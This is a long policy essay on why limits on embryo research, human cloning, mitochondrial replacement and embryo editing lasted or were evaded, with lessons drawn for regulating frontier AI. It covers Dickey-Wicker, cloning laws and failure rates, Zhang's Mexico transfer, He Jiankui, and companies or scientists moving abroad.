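CMDA, an American association of Christian doctors and dentists, points out that Congresses and presidents of both parties have renewed Dickey-Wicker. It takes this as evidence of a consensus that taxpayers should not fund controversial work on embryos. The record mostly supports that claim, but a consensus about funding is not agreement about the morality of the research. The Congress that voted in 2007 to fund research on newer stem cell lines also renewed the rider. A member who sees nothing wrong with the research can still think that people who regard it as killing should not have to pay for it. The other limits didn't rest on moral agreement about embryos either, since 228 members of the Bundestag opposed the new date and 193 members of the Commons voted against embryo research.

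Inertia explains more about why some limits lasted. Dickey-Wicker and Bush's 2001 limit both withheld federal money in the same dispute in the same country. A president's signature ended the 2001 limit, but ending Dickey-Wicker would have required a majority in Congress willing to vote to fund the destruction of embryos. The comparison is imperfect because the 2001 limit probably affected more stem cell scientists. Dickey-Wicker bars federal money for work on embryos, including making new stem cell lines, while Bush's rule also denied it to scientists who only wanted to use newer lines.

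The fetal tissue rules help separate the effect of a limit's legal form from the effect of its burden on researchers. The rules affected a small field, with fewer than a hundred NIH projects by 2024, yet they changed three times in seven years because a new administration could cancel them by itself. The 14-day limit was protected by statute both before and after 2016, but that year it became a greater burden on researchers. Almost nobody had challenged it for a quarter of a century, and soon its own regulator was arguing against it. A limit's legal form seems to determine how hard it is to end, while its burden on researchers determines how hard people try to end it.

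Germany's ban on deriving embryonic stem cells is the main exception, because it lasted even though it burdened scientists. Moral conviction probably mattered there, and Germany had particular historical reasons for it. But parliament kept the ban partly by letting scientists import the cells they could not make, which eased that burden.

The next test of the American rules will come in 2027. *Dozens of Pro-Life Groups Urge Trump to Veto Any Democrat Pro-Abortion Bills* (Ertelt, 2026) reports that anti-abortion organisations have asked the president to reject any bill that weakens existing limits once Democrats control Congress. If inertia protects the rider, it should survive, as it did under earlier Democratic majorities. The NIH pause and the fetal tissue rules are safe from Congress as long as the president is willing to veto changes, but they could disappear after he leaves office in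 2029.

A limit on AI could start to restrict companies soon after it took effect. The public had 26 years to get used to Britain's 14-day rule on embryo research before the rule stopped an experiment. Biden's October 2023 order required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no known model had reached at the time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 had passed it by February 2025. If the order had banned training above that level, companies would have been pressing to raise the limit within sixteen months, before most voters had heard of it.

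## Why no human clone is known to have been born

The most widely supported prohibition, a ban on cloning children, never became federal law in the United States. Politicians of both parties have said since 1997 that nobody should clone a child, and polls have consistently shown that the public agrees. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a child in the United States or anywhere else. Max Tegmark attributes this to disgust. Laws in other places, the procedure's failure rate and a shortage of people who wanted a clone could also explain it. Each explanation has a different implication for AI.

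### Laws with gaps in them

Congress failed to act because its members could not agree about research cloning. The New Atlantis traces the split to the first year after the Dolly announcement. Some bills, mostly from Republicans, would have banned creating a cloned embryo for any purpose, while others, mostly from Democrats, would have banned only transferring one to a woman's uterus. Opponents called the second kind "clone-and-kill" bills, because they would have let a scientist who made a cloned embryo only freeze it forever or destroy it.

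The House passed a complete ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001, and passed it again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban that covered only cloned pregnancies by 213 votes to 204. Many of the 213 must have thought it wrong to clone a child, but they apparently preferred no law to one that seemed to approve of research cloning.

In a 1998 letter, the Food and Drug Administration said that anyone who wanted to clone a person already needed its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds. It sent the letter only to the boards that review research at universities and hospitals. But in 2001 its investigators visited a West Virginia laboratory where a company called Clonaid hoped to clone a dead baby for his father, and the company agreed not to go ahead in the United States.

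By 2015 seven states had banned all human cloning and ten had banned only cloned pregnancies, while more than half had no law on cloning. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team made the first stem cell lines from cloned human embryos in 2013 in Oregon, which had no such law. State law would not have stopped anyone there from trying to start a pregnancy with such an embryo, but there is no sign that anyone tried. Rules on paying for eggs had more practical effect. The team had paid women up to $5,000 for their eggs. California forbids such payments, so its publicly funded laboratories could not use the new lines.

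British law also appeared to have a gap, because the 1990 Act defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, which a cloned embryo never goes through. The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion party, argued in court that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos, and in November 2001 a judge agreed. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Higher courts later overturned the judge's ruling.

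Countries found it easier to agree when they avoided the status of the embryo. In 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. It lets each country decide what counts as a human being, so both countries that allow research cloning and countries that forbid it could sign. The protocol binds only countries that ratify it, and neither Britain nor Germany has ratified it.

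The American dispute recurred at the United Nations. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning alone, and nearly every government would probably have accepted it. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it cover research cloning too. In November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and in March 2005 the General Assembly adopted its non-binding declaration instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

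By then, more than thirty countries had banned all human cloning and others had banned cloned pregnancies, but many places still had no ban. Law therefore can't be the main reason no human clone is known to have been born, though it hindered the few people who wanted to make one.

Advocates of limits on AI could repeat the mistake that Congress made. Some want to ban only superintelligence and others want to halt all frontier models, and each group could vote down the other's bill even though both want superintelligence banned. They will also have to choose whether a law should define the banned method or the banned result. American cloning bills described a specific procedure, as a law on training runs above a certain size would. Canada's 2004 law forbids creating a human clone "by using any technique", which covers methods nobody has invented yet. An AI law written that way would be less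 likely to become outdated as methods change, but prosecutors would have to show that a system was superintelligent. A clone is easy to recognise from its DNA, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

### Condemnation, and the people who ignored it

Many of the scientists who knew most about cloning condemned its use on people. In March 2001 Ian Wilmut and the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch published "Don't Clone Humans!" in *Science*, arguing mainly from the deaths and deformities of cloned animals. In 2009 President Obama called cloning a child "dangerous, profoundly wrong" as he loosened the rules on stem cell funding.

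Wilmut and Jaenisch were responding to two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori in Italy and Panayiotis Zavos in the United States, who had announced that they would clone children for infertile couples. In April 2002 Antinori reportedly said that a woman was eight weeks pregnant with a clone, but neither a child nor any evidence appeared. That December Clonaid, a company belonging to the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. Clonaid promised DNA tests but never produced them. In January 2004 Zavos said he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, and a few weeks later he said she was not pregnant.

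Stigma didn't deter these people, who had little standing among cloning scientists to lose and gained worldwide publicity, but it probably deterred the few teams with the skill to succeed. Members of those teams worked for universities, ethics boards reviewed their work, and many of them sincerely thought human cloning was wrong. A taboo that deters experts is enough to prevent something that outsiders can't do without them.

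Some people expected condemnation to make matters worse. *Good-bye Dolly,…*, a 1997 column in MIT Technology Review, argued that a ban would drive cloning out of public view. The columnist regretted having urged the government not to fund research on test-tube babies, because the work moved into private clinics that nobody regulated. In California, doctors gave women's eggs and embryos to other patients without permission. The column proposed public funding for some cloning research, at first on animals, so that the public could oversee it.

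Human cloning began under much the same conditions as IVF. Many people found both repugnant, the federal government would not fund either, and private clinics in most states were free to pursue them. But IVF has produced millions of children and cloning has produced no known children, so disgust and the lack of federal money can't fully explain the difference.

### What happens to cloned embryos

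A skin cell has switched off most of the genes that an embryo needs. When researchers put its nucleus into an egg, the egg can reset the nucleus but often does so incompletely, and the embryo's cells then keep behaving partly like skin cells. The placenta also often develops badly, which causes many of the miscarriages. The New Atlantis reports that as late as 2010, only about 1 to 3 percent of cloned animal embryos transferred to females led to a live birth.

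The rate of defects in cloned animals varies widely by species. Surveys typically found defects in 10 percent or fewer of the cloned mice and pigs born, while in cattle the figure ranged from none to all, with a median of 44 percent. The results with monkeys matter most for judging the danger to people.

| Attempt | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
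| Sheep (Dolly), 1996 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Rhesus monkeys, reported 2010 | 67 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Crab-eating macaques from fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Crab-eating macaques from adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 22 | 2, both short-lived |
| Rhesus monkey with a substitute placenta, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The 2018 macaques came from a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai. According to the review *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*, the team improved the embryos' development with an enzyme and a drug that make silenced genes easier to switch back on by acting on the proteins around which DNA is wound. The two healthy animals were cloned from the cells of a fetus. Copying a living adult would require adult cells. When the team used adult cells, half the surrogates became pregnant, but 20 of the 22 pregnancies produced no live baby, and the two babies born alive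 soon died.

The technique then improved. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, took cells from a monkey that had already been born and got five clones from 325 embryos in 65 surrogates. For the 2024 monkey, described in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application*, scientists put the inner cells of a cloned embryo into an ordinary fertilised embryo whose own inner cells they had removed, so that the ordinary embryo supplied the cells that form the placenta. The clone was alive at 17 months. A clinic that copied this method would have to destroy a fertilised human embryo for each clone it attempted, which would raise the objection to embryo research again.

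Cloning remains inefficient despite better methods, even in farm animals, where scientists have had the most practice. *Swine clones* describes the process as too inefficient for anything but valuable animals. In a recent study, *Production and Functional Verification of 8‐Gene‐Edited Donor Pigs for Xenotransplantation*, scientists transferred about 8,000 embryos to 17 sows to produce pigs whose organs a human body might tolerate. Six sows became pregnant and bore 28 piglets, 24 of them alive.

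Human embryos were hard to clone. In 2004 and 2005 Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have made stem cell lines from cloned human embryos, including 11 matched to patients. Investigators at Seoul National University found that he had fabricated the evidence and that his laboratory had used more than 2,000 eggs without producing a cloned line. The only real line he reported probably came from an egg that had begun dividing with only its own DNA. If Clonaid's claim were true, a small religious company would have cloned a healthy baby in 2002, while a large, well-funded laboratory could not get a stem cell line from a cloned embryo.

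When Mitalipov's team succeeded in 2013, about one in five of its cloned embryos reached the blastocyst stage, compared with roughly half of IVF embryos. A team that repeated the work in 2014 said to expect about 10 percent of eggs to reach that stage.

Difficulty and stigma are hard to separate as explanations, because a procedure that nobody will practise does not improve. But The New Atlantis notes that NIH gave more than three dozen grants for cloning research in non-human primates between 1991 and 2004, and hardly anyone tried to ban it. Scientists still did not clone monkeys from body cells until 2018, 22 years after Dolly, so much of the difficulty must have been biological.

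But difficulty has not always stopped doctors. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed IVF in Britain, transferred more than a hundred embryos to women in the 1970s and got two live births. Cloning macaques from fetal cells produced about as many births per transfer. However, most IVF embryos failed to implant, while many cloned ones die late in pregnancy or soon after birth. Edwards and Steptoe's patients also had a strong reason to keep trying, because they had no other way to have a child who was genetically their own.

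### Who would want a clone

People who might want a cloned child usually have a better option. The New Atlantis describes a couple who both carry the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. A clone of either parent would not have the disease, but neither would a child from a donor's egg or sperm, or from an IVF embryo that doctors had tested. Parents of a child with leukaemia might clone the child to obtain matching bone marrow, but doctors have long used marrow from siblings and unrelated donors. Someone who wanted an exceptionally clever child could clone an exceptionally clever person, but the child would share only that person's genes, not their upbringing.

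That leaves people who want a particular person back, like the father in West Virginia. Cloning can't bring that person back. Robin Lovell-Badge, in remarks reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project, said that parents who cloned a dead child would get somebody "clearly not the same person", which would make the loss more traumatic for everyone. Some infertile people and same-sex couples would have a stronger reason to want a clone, but few would have no acceptable alternative.

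A clinic would therefore have had few customers and a high risk of lawsuits from women who miscarried or bore sick children. Scientists could have learned little from a cloned child that they could not learn from cloned monkeys. Cloning a child would have made a scientist famous but ended their career.

Companies openly clone animals when there are buyers. *Endangered Przewalski’s Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* describes how ViaGen Pets & Equine, a Texas company, put 11 cloned embryos into 11 mares to revive the genes of a horse whose cells a zoo had frozen. The company usually clones pets and sport horses. An owner who wants another horse with a champion's build wants something genes can supply, and can accept a dozen failures to get it.

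Demand for human clones could grow if they offered something more valuable than a child. In March 2026 the California company R3 Bio said it had raised money to grow monkey "organ sacks", bodies without brains, as an alternative to animal testing. Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* recounts an investigation which found that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched brainless human clones to investors as replacement bodies for the old or ill. The company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", though a co-founder defended the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions".

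Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) mocks a later statement on R3 Bio's website, which says that the company works with cell cultures, not live primates, but does not address whether the reports were accurate. The plan is very far from working in any case. Jose Cibelli, who tried to clone human embryos in the early 2000s, pointed out that without artificial wombs, a woman would have to agree to carry a fetus "that is going to be abnormal". The episode suggests that the taboo is still strong enough for a company to deny any such ambition, and that some people will consider breaking it for a longer life.

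In July 2026 Bryan Johnson, a wealthy campaigner against ageing, said he had cloned himself "as a newborn". *Bryan Johnson Says He’s Cloned Himself “As a Newborn”* (Landymore, 2026) explains that he had only reprogrammed some of his own cells and was keeping them in a dish.

### The substitute for research cloning

Research cloning had a much stronger purpose than reproductive cloning because it promised cells that matched a patient. Reprogrammed cells now serve most of that purpose, since they carry the patient's own genes and a laboratory can make them from a little skin or blood, without eggs. Wilmut, who held a British licence to clone human embryos, announced in late 2007 that he would give up the technique in favour of reprogramming. By the time Mitalipov's method worked, in 2013, most laboratories that wanted matched cells had already had a simpler method for six years.

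The availability of reprogrammed cells explains why research cloning stayed small, but only indirectly why there are no known cloned children, because those cells were no substitute for people who wanted a cloned child. If research cloning had become routine, hundreds of laboratories might have learned to make good cloned embryos, and a few of the people they trained might have been willing to transfer one to a uterus.

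Supporters of the 2001 funding limit have a reason to credit it with Shinya Yamanaka's discovery, since a limit that pushes scientists to find an acceptable method looks much better than one that only slows them down. Yamanaka's own account gives them some support. He has described looking at an embryo through a microscope at a friend's clinic, thinking of his daughters, and feeling that there must be another way. But he worked in Japan and set himself the problem around 2000, before Bush's limit existed, so the limit did not create his moral concern. Japan also had strict rules for human embryonic stem cells, but Yamanaka's first success was in mice, which those rules did not cover.

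The discovery also depended on the disputed research. ISSCR's *Statement on the Scientific and Therapeutic Value* says that "without hES cell research, there would be no iPS cells", meaning that there would be no reprogrammed cells without research on human embryonic stem cells. That is too strong for the mouse experiments, in which Yamanaka's team started with 24 genes, many of them important in mouse embryonic stem cells, and narrowed the list to four. The claim is more plausible for human cells, because scientists needed to know what a human embryonic stem cell looked like and how to keep one alive. James Thomson's laboratory, which had grown the first human embryonic stem cell lines, reported reprogrammed human cells in the same week of November 2007 as Yamanaka's team did.

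Cloning research also contributed to the invention of reprogrammed cells. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* dates the first cloned animals to 1957, when scientists produced frogs by nuclear transfer. John Gurdon's later frog experiments showed that the nucleus of a specialised cell could still direct the growth of a whole animal, and he shared a Nobel Prize with Yamanaka in 2012. So the limits may have encouraged American scientists to adopt reprogrammed cells quickly once they existed, as their 67 percent share of the early papers suggests, but there is little evidence that the limits brought the invention forward. A worldwide ban on embryonic stem cell research could well have delayed it.

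Reprogrammed cells have not fully replaced embryonic stem cells. NIH (2026) reports that its support for embryonic stem cell research has been roughly level since 2019, while its support for reprogrammed cells keeps rising. Embryonic cells still serve as a benchmark, and they are the starting material for treatments in late trials, including, according to ISSCR, one for a form of epilepsy that drugs don't control. A company that switched to reprogrammed cells now would have to repeat years of safety work.

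Opponents of embryo research often mention another alternative, stem cells from adult tissue or umbilical cords, which they say can treat 75 diseases. ISSCR replies that nearly all of these are diseases of the blood-forming system. Cord blood cannot produce the brain or pancreas cells that the current trials need.

### Embryo editing as a test

The case of He Jiankui helps to separate the explanations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists condemned embryo editing for reproduction almost as widely as they condemned cloning, and there was little medical demand for it, since the parents could have had healthy children without it. But editing an embryo was fairly easy. A single ambitious scientist could do it with an IVF laboratory and a tool that thousands of biologists knew how to use.

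The histories of IVF, gene editing and cloning suggest that condemnation alone doesn't reliably prevent a technology. Doctors persisted with IVF through condemnation and years of failure because so many patients wanted it. He Jiankui defied condemnation without many patients because the method was already available. Cloning a child was difficult and had almost no use, so stigma had to deter only a few people, most of whom could be pressured through their employers. Three cases cannot prove this, and a clone could exist in secret, but low demand and technical difficulty are probably the main reasons no human clone is known to have been born. Stigma also made an attempt unthinkable for the few capable teams, and laws ruled out some of the places where others might have tried.

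If that is right, the absence of human clones is weak evidence that moral condemnation could stop frontier AI. Superintelligence may turn out to be very difficult to build, but that would help a taboo hold only if nobody were paid to solve the problem, and AI companies already have a working product and paying customers. Each improvement in AI earns money that can fund the next. A human cloning programme would have had nothing to sell until the first healthy child was born, and the market for cloned livestock and pets was too small to fund the years of failure before that.

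Stigma would also have to work differently against AI. It kept experts from starting to clone humans, which none of them had built a career on, but it would have to make thousands of well-paid people stop AI work they already do among colleagues who admire it. Geoffrey Miller's theory of backlash still looks strongest on talent, because a training run needs a large organisation, whereas He Jiankui needed only a small one. The public might shame enough researchers to slow a company down, even if it could not shame them all.

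A substitute for frontier AI would do more than disgust to restrain it, if one existed. Reprogrammed cells succeeded as a substitute for research cloning because they gave scientists almost exactly what they had wanted from it. The nearest candidate for AI is a system built for a single purpose, such as predicting protein shapes, which could deliver some of the medical benefits without general abilities. But many customers are paying for generality, since they want one system that can write, program and do research.

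In one respect, restraint should be easier with AI than with cloning. Cloning endangered the child and the woman who carried it, while a reckless doctor risked only a damaged reputation and perhaps a prison sentence. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, its builders would be among the victims, which would remove much of the reward for breaking a taboo or a law. But this would deter only developers who believe it, and they would need less stigma to hold them back.

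## How forbidden procedures moved to permissive countries

Hardly anyone needed a cloned child, so few people had a reason to set up a cloning clinic abroad. Mitochondrial replacement and embryo editing, which American rules also forbid, have both attracted patients or investors, and some of that work has moved to other countries. Its history gives some idea of whether AI developers would leave a country that banned their work.

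### Mitochondrial replacement

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of DNA outside the nucleus, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can kill a child in infancy. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose own nuclear DNA they have removed. The technique resembles cloning, but the child inherits nuclear DNA from two parents and is not a genetic copy of anyone.

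A daughter born this way will pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the technique counts as a heritable genetic modification and falls under the rider that keeps the FDA from reviewing such trials. The rider was due to expire in September 2016, according to Cohen and Adashi's *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (2016), but Congress has kept renewing it. OPB's *Oregon researchers frustrated by federal genetic testing block* reports that a team at Oregon Health & Science University was about to submit a study of mitochondrial replacement when Congress moved to block it.

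The rider works partly because it says that no application may take effect. An application to test a treatment on people normally takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so if the agency merely stopped reading applications, they would all go through. The version in the 2027 budget measure, as FDA Law Blog describes it, includes this clause and also forbids the agency to spend money on receiving an application. When a House committee restored the rider in 2019, several Democrats supported it reluctantly and asked for a study of allowing mitochondrial replacement, according to BioCentury's *House committee votes to reinstate human germline gene editing ban* (2019). Congress still has not made an exception.

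John Zhang, who runs a fertility clinic in New York, got around the rider by splitting the procedure between two countries. His patients were a Jordanian couple whose two children had died of a mitochondrial disease. *Response*, a reply in the journal that published Zhang's results, defends the legality of the arrangement and lists the steps. Zhang's team collected the eggs, replaced the mitochondria, and tested and froze the embryos in New York, then sent a frozen embryo to his clinic in Mexico for transfer to the mother. According to Gizmodo's *The FDA Is Cracking Down on the Doctor*, American rules blocked the transfer, while Mexican rules made it hard to create the embryo there. Zhang therefore did each step where he thought it was allowed. The couple's son was born in April 2016.

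About two weeks later Zhang asked the FDA for a meeting to discuss a clinical trial. The agency refused, and he promised not to use the technique again without permission. But his new company, Darwin Life, went on advertising it to Americans for up to $100,000. The plan was still to make the embryos in the United States and transfer them elsewhere. In a warning letter to Zhang that August, FDA (2017) objected to the exported embryo as well as the advertising. Zhang had marketed the method for infertility as well as mitochondrial disease, according to BioNews.

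Infertility soon became the main use abroad. In January 2017, a clinic in Kyiv announced a birth to a woman who had no mitochondrial disease but whose IVF attempts had failed. The clinic later joined Zhang's company to seek foreign patients. A Greek and Spanish team reported six babies from a trial with 25 infertile couples. In one of the six, the mother's own mitochondria had multiplied to between 30 and 60 percent of the total, which could be disastrous in a family with mitochondrial disease but would not matter much to an infertile couple. Infertile patients far outnumber carriers of the disease, so the American rule left part of the field to clinics that had a commercial reason to favor infertile patients, despite much weaker evidence that the technique helps them.

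Britain's Parliament voted in 2015 to allow mitochondrial replacement, but only to prevent serious disease. The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and judged each patient's case separately. The first British births became public in 2023, seven years after the one in Mexico. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight babies born to seven women. Five had no detectable faulty mitochondria, and the other three had levels that the doctors thought too low to cause disease. The team is following the children's health, whereas the parents in Zhang's case declined further routine testing of their son. Doctors have learned more about the method's safety from the eight British children than from the earlier births abroad.

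The American rider did not stop mitochondrial replacement, but only a little of it moved abroad. Clinics there have reported a small number of births, and the Oregon study never started.

### He Jiankui and the law that came afterwards

He Jiankui trained in the United States but edited the embryos in China, where he had a university post in Shenzhen, so his experiment did not move between countries. He wanted to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and he recruited couples in which the father carried the virus. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a modified embryo but set no criminal penalty. A provincial investigation found that he had raised the money himself, avoided supervision and used a forged ethics approval.

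In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui, the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. The court convicted him of practising medicine without a licence because China had no specific law against what he had done. Since March 2021, anyone in China who implants an edited or cloned human embryo faces prison, for up to seven years in the worst cases. The law is one of the clearest criminal bans on making edited babies or cloning a child.

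China had tightened its rules in this way before. After the FDA restricted a related fertility treatment in 2001, Zhang and colleagues at New York University worked with a hospital in Guangzhou to try an early form of mitochondrial replacement. The patient became pregnant with triplets in 2003, but none survived. China banned the technique that year.

These laws apply only within the countries that passed them. The Hastings Center's *Transcending Borders in the Ethical Oversight of Human Genome Editing* points out that a Chinese ban has no official status elsewhere and calls the international summits on gene editing largely ineffective at building global oversight. Even so, nobody is known to have taken up He Jiankui's work in another country. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he planned to edit embryos for deaf couples. Russia's health ministry called such work premature,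 and Rebrikov has not announced a pregnancy.

Research that edits embryos without starting a pregnancy never had to leave the United States, where it is legal with private money. Scientific American reports that Chinese laboratories have used base editing on embryos since 2017, in at least one case with an American collaborator. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which avoids many of the errors of earlier methods. Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University published results with it in 2026. Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, meaning that their cells differed genetically. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it cannot be sure that the rest are correct. Zimmer (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens IVF embryos, will support the next stage of Egli's work, since federal money is unavailable. The Dickey-Wicker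 Amendment has thus changed who funds this research without driving it abroad.

### Companies looking for a country

Since 2025, several American companies have said they want to edit embryos for use in pregnancies. Reports that they plan to go abroad are common, but there is little evidence that any of them has done so.

Preventive has the most money. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, told NPR (2025) in August that his investment firm was still evaluating whether to help build such a company. By October he had launched one with $30 million, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (2026). The Wall Street Journal found that Preventive's backers included the family office of OpenAI's Sam Altman, and that the company was considering the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Journal reporter Katherine Long said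 in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that executives had privately mentioned a couple who were interested in taking part. Harrington called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research showed the method was safe. Long could not establish how an arrangement with the Emirates would work.

Bootstrap Bio hopes to sell more than disease prevention, and on its website the company asks why only the smart should have access to "smart genes". A June 2025 Bloomberg report, republished by Jewish World Review, describes business plans for human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. It is less clear that these trials would involve embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a podcast in which co-founder Chase Denecke discussed gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras that sets many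 of its own rules.

Cathy Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, has by contrast promised to "operate exclusively in the United States." She started it immediately after Manhattan Genomics, which she co-founded, closed in March 2026 following a dispute between its founders. In its launch statement, Origin describes itself as solely focused on research, and it would offer mitochondrial replacement only if a new law allowed it. That September, it was testing its technique on cells in New York (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). A company that wants American patients and regulators to trust it has a good reason not to start in Honduras.

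Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that someone with enough funding could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Undark contrasts this with an estimate by three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade". *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that these bodies also called for a ten-year ban. Both predictions could be right, because starting a pregnancy does not require understanding the risks.

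Some gene therapy companies have set up in Próspera, a special zone in Honduras. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, Minicircle opened a clinical site there in 2021 but kept its headquarters and another site in Texas, and Unlimited Bio, which works on ageing, incorporated in Próspera in 2025. Both treat or plan to treat adults. Próspera's legal position is uncertain, because the Honduran supreme court ruled in 2024 that the law behind such zones was unconstitutional.

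Embryo editing companies may be slow to move because the obvious medical market is tiny. Most couples can have their IVF embryos tested instead, so editing has a clear advantage only when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen such births occur in the United States each year. Berry concluded that embryo editing makes sense only for enhancement. Editing for height or intelligence could attract far more customers, but many genes each have a small influence on those traits, and experts doubt that editing would have much effect.

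Companies also need permission from the owners of the tools. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a newer method called prime editing, told Undark that its licences forbid use on embryos intended for pregnancy or any other change to the human germline. A clinic in a permissive country might ignore the licence, but it would risk a lawsuit wherever the institute holds patents, and investors would notice. The licence terms are the kind of refusal Geoffrey Miller expects from suppliers.

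### Scientists who moved

Governments that wanted a stem cell industry tried to hire researchers whom other countries had discouraged. Aaron Levine reported in 2006 that American stem cell researchers were more likely than biologists in less controversial fields to get job offers from abroad. He later found that stem cell scientists preferred American states whose policies supported the research. Job offers and preferences show where scientists might go, but a scientist can use an offer to negotiate a better position at home and stay.

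A few well-known researchers left. Roger Pedersen, a leading American researcher on human embryonic stem cells, announced in July 2001 that he was moving from San Francisco to Cambridge. President Bush set the funding limit some weeks later, so Pedersen was reacting to the prospect of a restriction. Britain offered him public money and settled law, which he could not count on in California.

Singapore offered more money and fewer restrictions. It opened a large biomedical campus called Biopolis in 2003 and recruited senior scientists from several countries. The cancer geneticists Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins turned down Stanford and moved there in 2006, partly because of American limits on stem cell research. In 2011 they returned to the United States to work at a hospital in Houston. By then Obama had ended the limit on federal funding for stem cell research, Texas had its own large fund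 for cancer research, and Singapore had begun to ask its scientists for more commercially useful results.

Only a few scientists moved. Their families, students and laboratories tied them to home, and many Americans could rely on foreign partners instead. Both recruiting countries also offered more than permission. Singapore had no large community of stem cell scientists, so it had to spend heavily to attract people, and it could not easily keep them once American policy changed.

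### How an AI developer's position differs

A fertility laboratory can move because it is small. Zhang needed a few skilled people, ordinary laboratory equipment and a frozen embryo that could travel by air. A company that trains frontier AI needs thousands of employees and enormous data centres, which it could not quickly replace abroad. But copying a finished model to another country takes less effort than shipping an embryo. If one country banned training and another banned public release, a developer could do what Zhang did by training in the second country and releasing from the first. To prevent this, governments would need to forbid the same steps, rather than each just having some law against dangerous AI.

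Zhang's patients had to travel to the clinic, but AI customers can use a model from home wherever it runs. This makes moving abroad more attractive to a developer than to a doctor, and it forces a government to deal with foreign services as well as domestic companies. The FDA could make it hard for Zhang to advertise to Americans, but it had no power over a patient who flew to Kyiv. A government could order app stores, cloud companies and business customers not to offer or use a banned model. Determined individuals would still find a way to use it, but most large firms would comply, and a developer depends on their money far more than a fertility clinic depends on any one patient's.

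The absence of a law abroad protected these clinics less than it seemed to. A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui under a general medical law, before China made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime. An AI developer in a country with no AI law would face a similar risk, since governments can use existing laws on security or computer crime against a company that embarrasses them. But He Jiankui's work embarrassed China and earned it no income. A government that expected AI to bring it wealth or military power would be slower to prosecute, and might change its laws to attract the company.

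An AI company would lose more than a clinic if its host country reversed its policy. A clinic that has to close can sell its microscopes and start again elsewhere, but a developer might have spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres in a small country whose next government or supreme court could shut them down. That risk should make places like Próspera unattractive for training frontier models, and it narrows the choice to rich, stable countries that already have the electricity and want the industry. There are few such countries, so a ban that included them would leave developers few places to go.

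Embryo editing was limited wherever it was tried because the scientists a clinic would want to hire agreed that it was wrong or premature. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about their work. A company that left the United States because of a ban might lose employees who refused to emigrate, but few of those who moved with it would feel ashamed. A government that had long wanted an AI industry might even welcome them, much as Singapore welcomed Copeland and Jenkins. An AI company also has less need to move all its staff. If a few dozen leading researchers went to a country that already had chips and engineers, they could bring much of their old employer's knowledge.

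## Whether opposition to AI is moral opposition of the same kind

Most scientists who could clone a child or start a pregnancy with an edited embryo think nobody should, and the public agrees. Whether frontier AI could become similarly taboo depends on how many of its opponents think building it is wrong in itself, and how many would accept it with job protections or safety tests.

### Opinion on cloning and embryos

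Almost every May since 2001, Gallup has asked Americans whether cloning humans is morally acceptable or morally wrong. In the first poll, 88 percent called it wrong and 7 percent acceptable, compared with 86 and 9 percent in May 2026. Acceptance peaked at 16 percent in 2018. The parties hardly differ. The Center for Genetics and Society's *America* (2012) reports that 10 percent of Republicans and 13 percent of Democrats accepted human cloning that year, and Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports similarly low acceptance in every party in 2026.

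Opinion on embryonic stem cell research has been divided and less steady. Gallup found that 52 percent of Americans accepted the research in 2002 and 64 percent in 2007. Acceptance fell to 57 percent in 2009, the year President Obama lifted the funding limit, and reached 66 percent in 2018. In 2012, 72 percent of Democrats but only 44 percent of Republicans accepted it, a gap of 28 points. The gap was between 24 and 38 points in 2026, so the parties are still far apart, but it is unclear from these figures whether the gap has widened since 2012.

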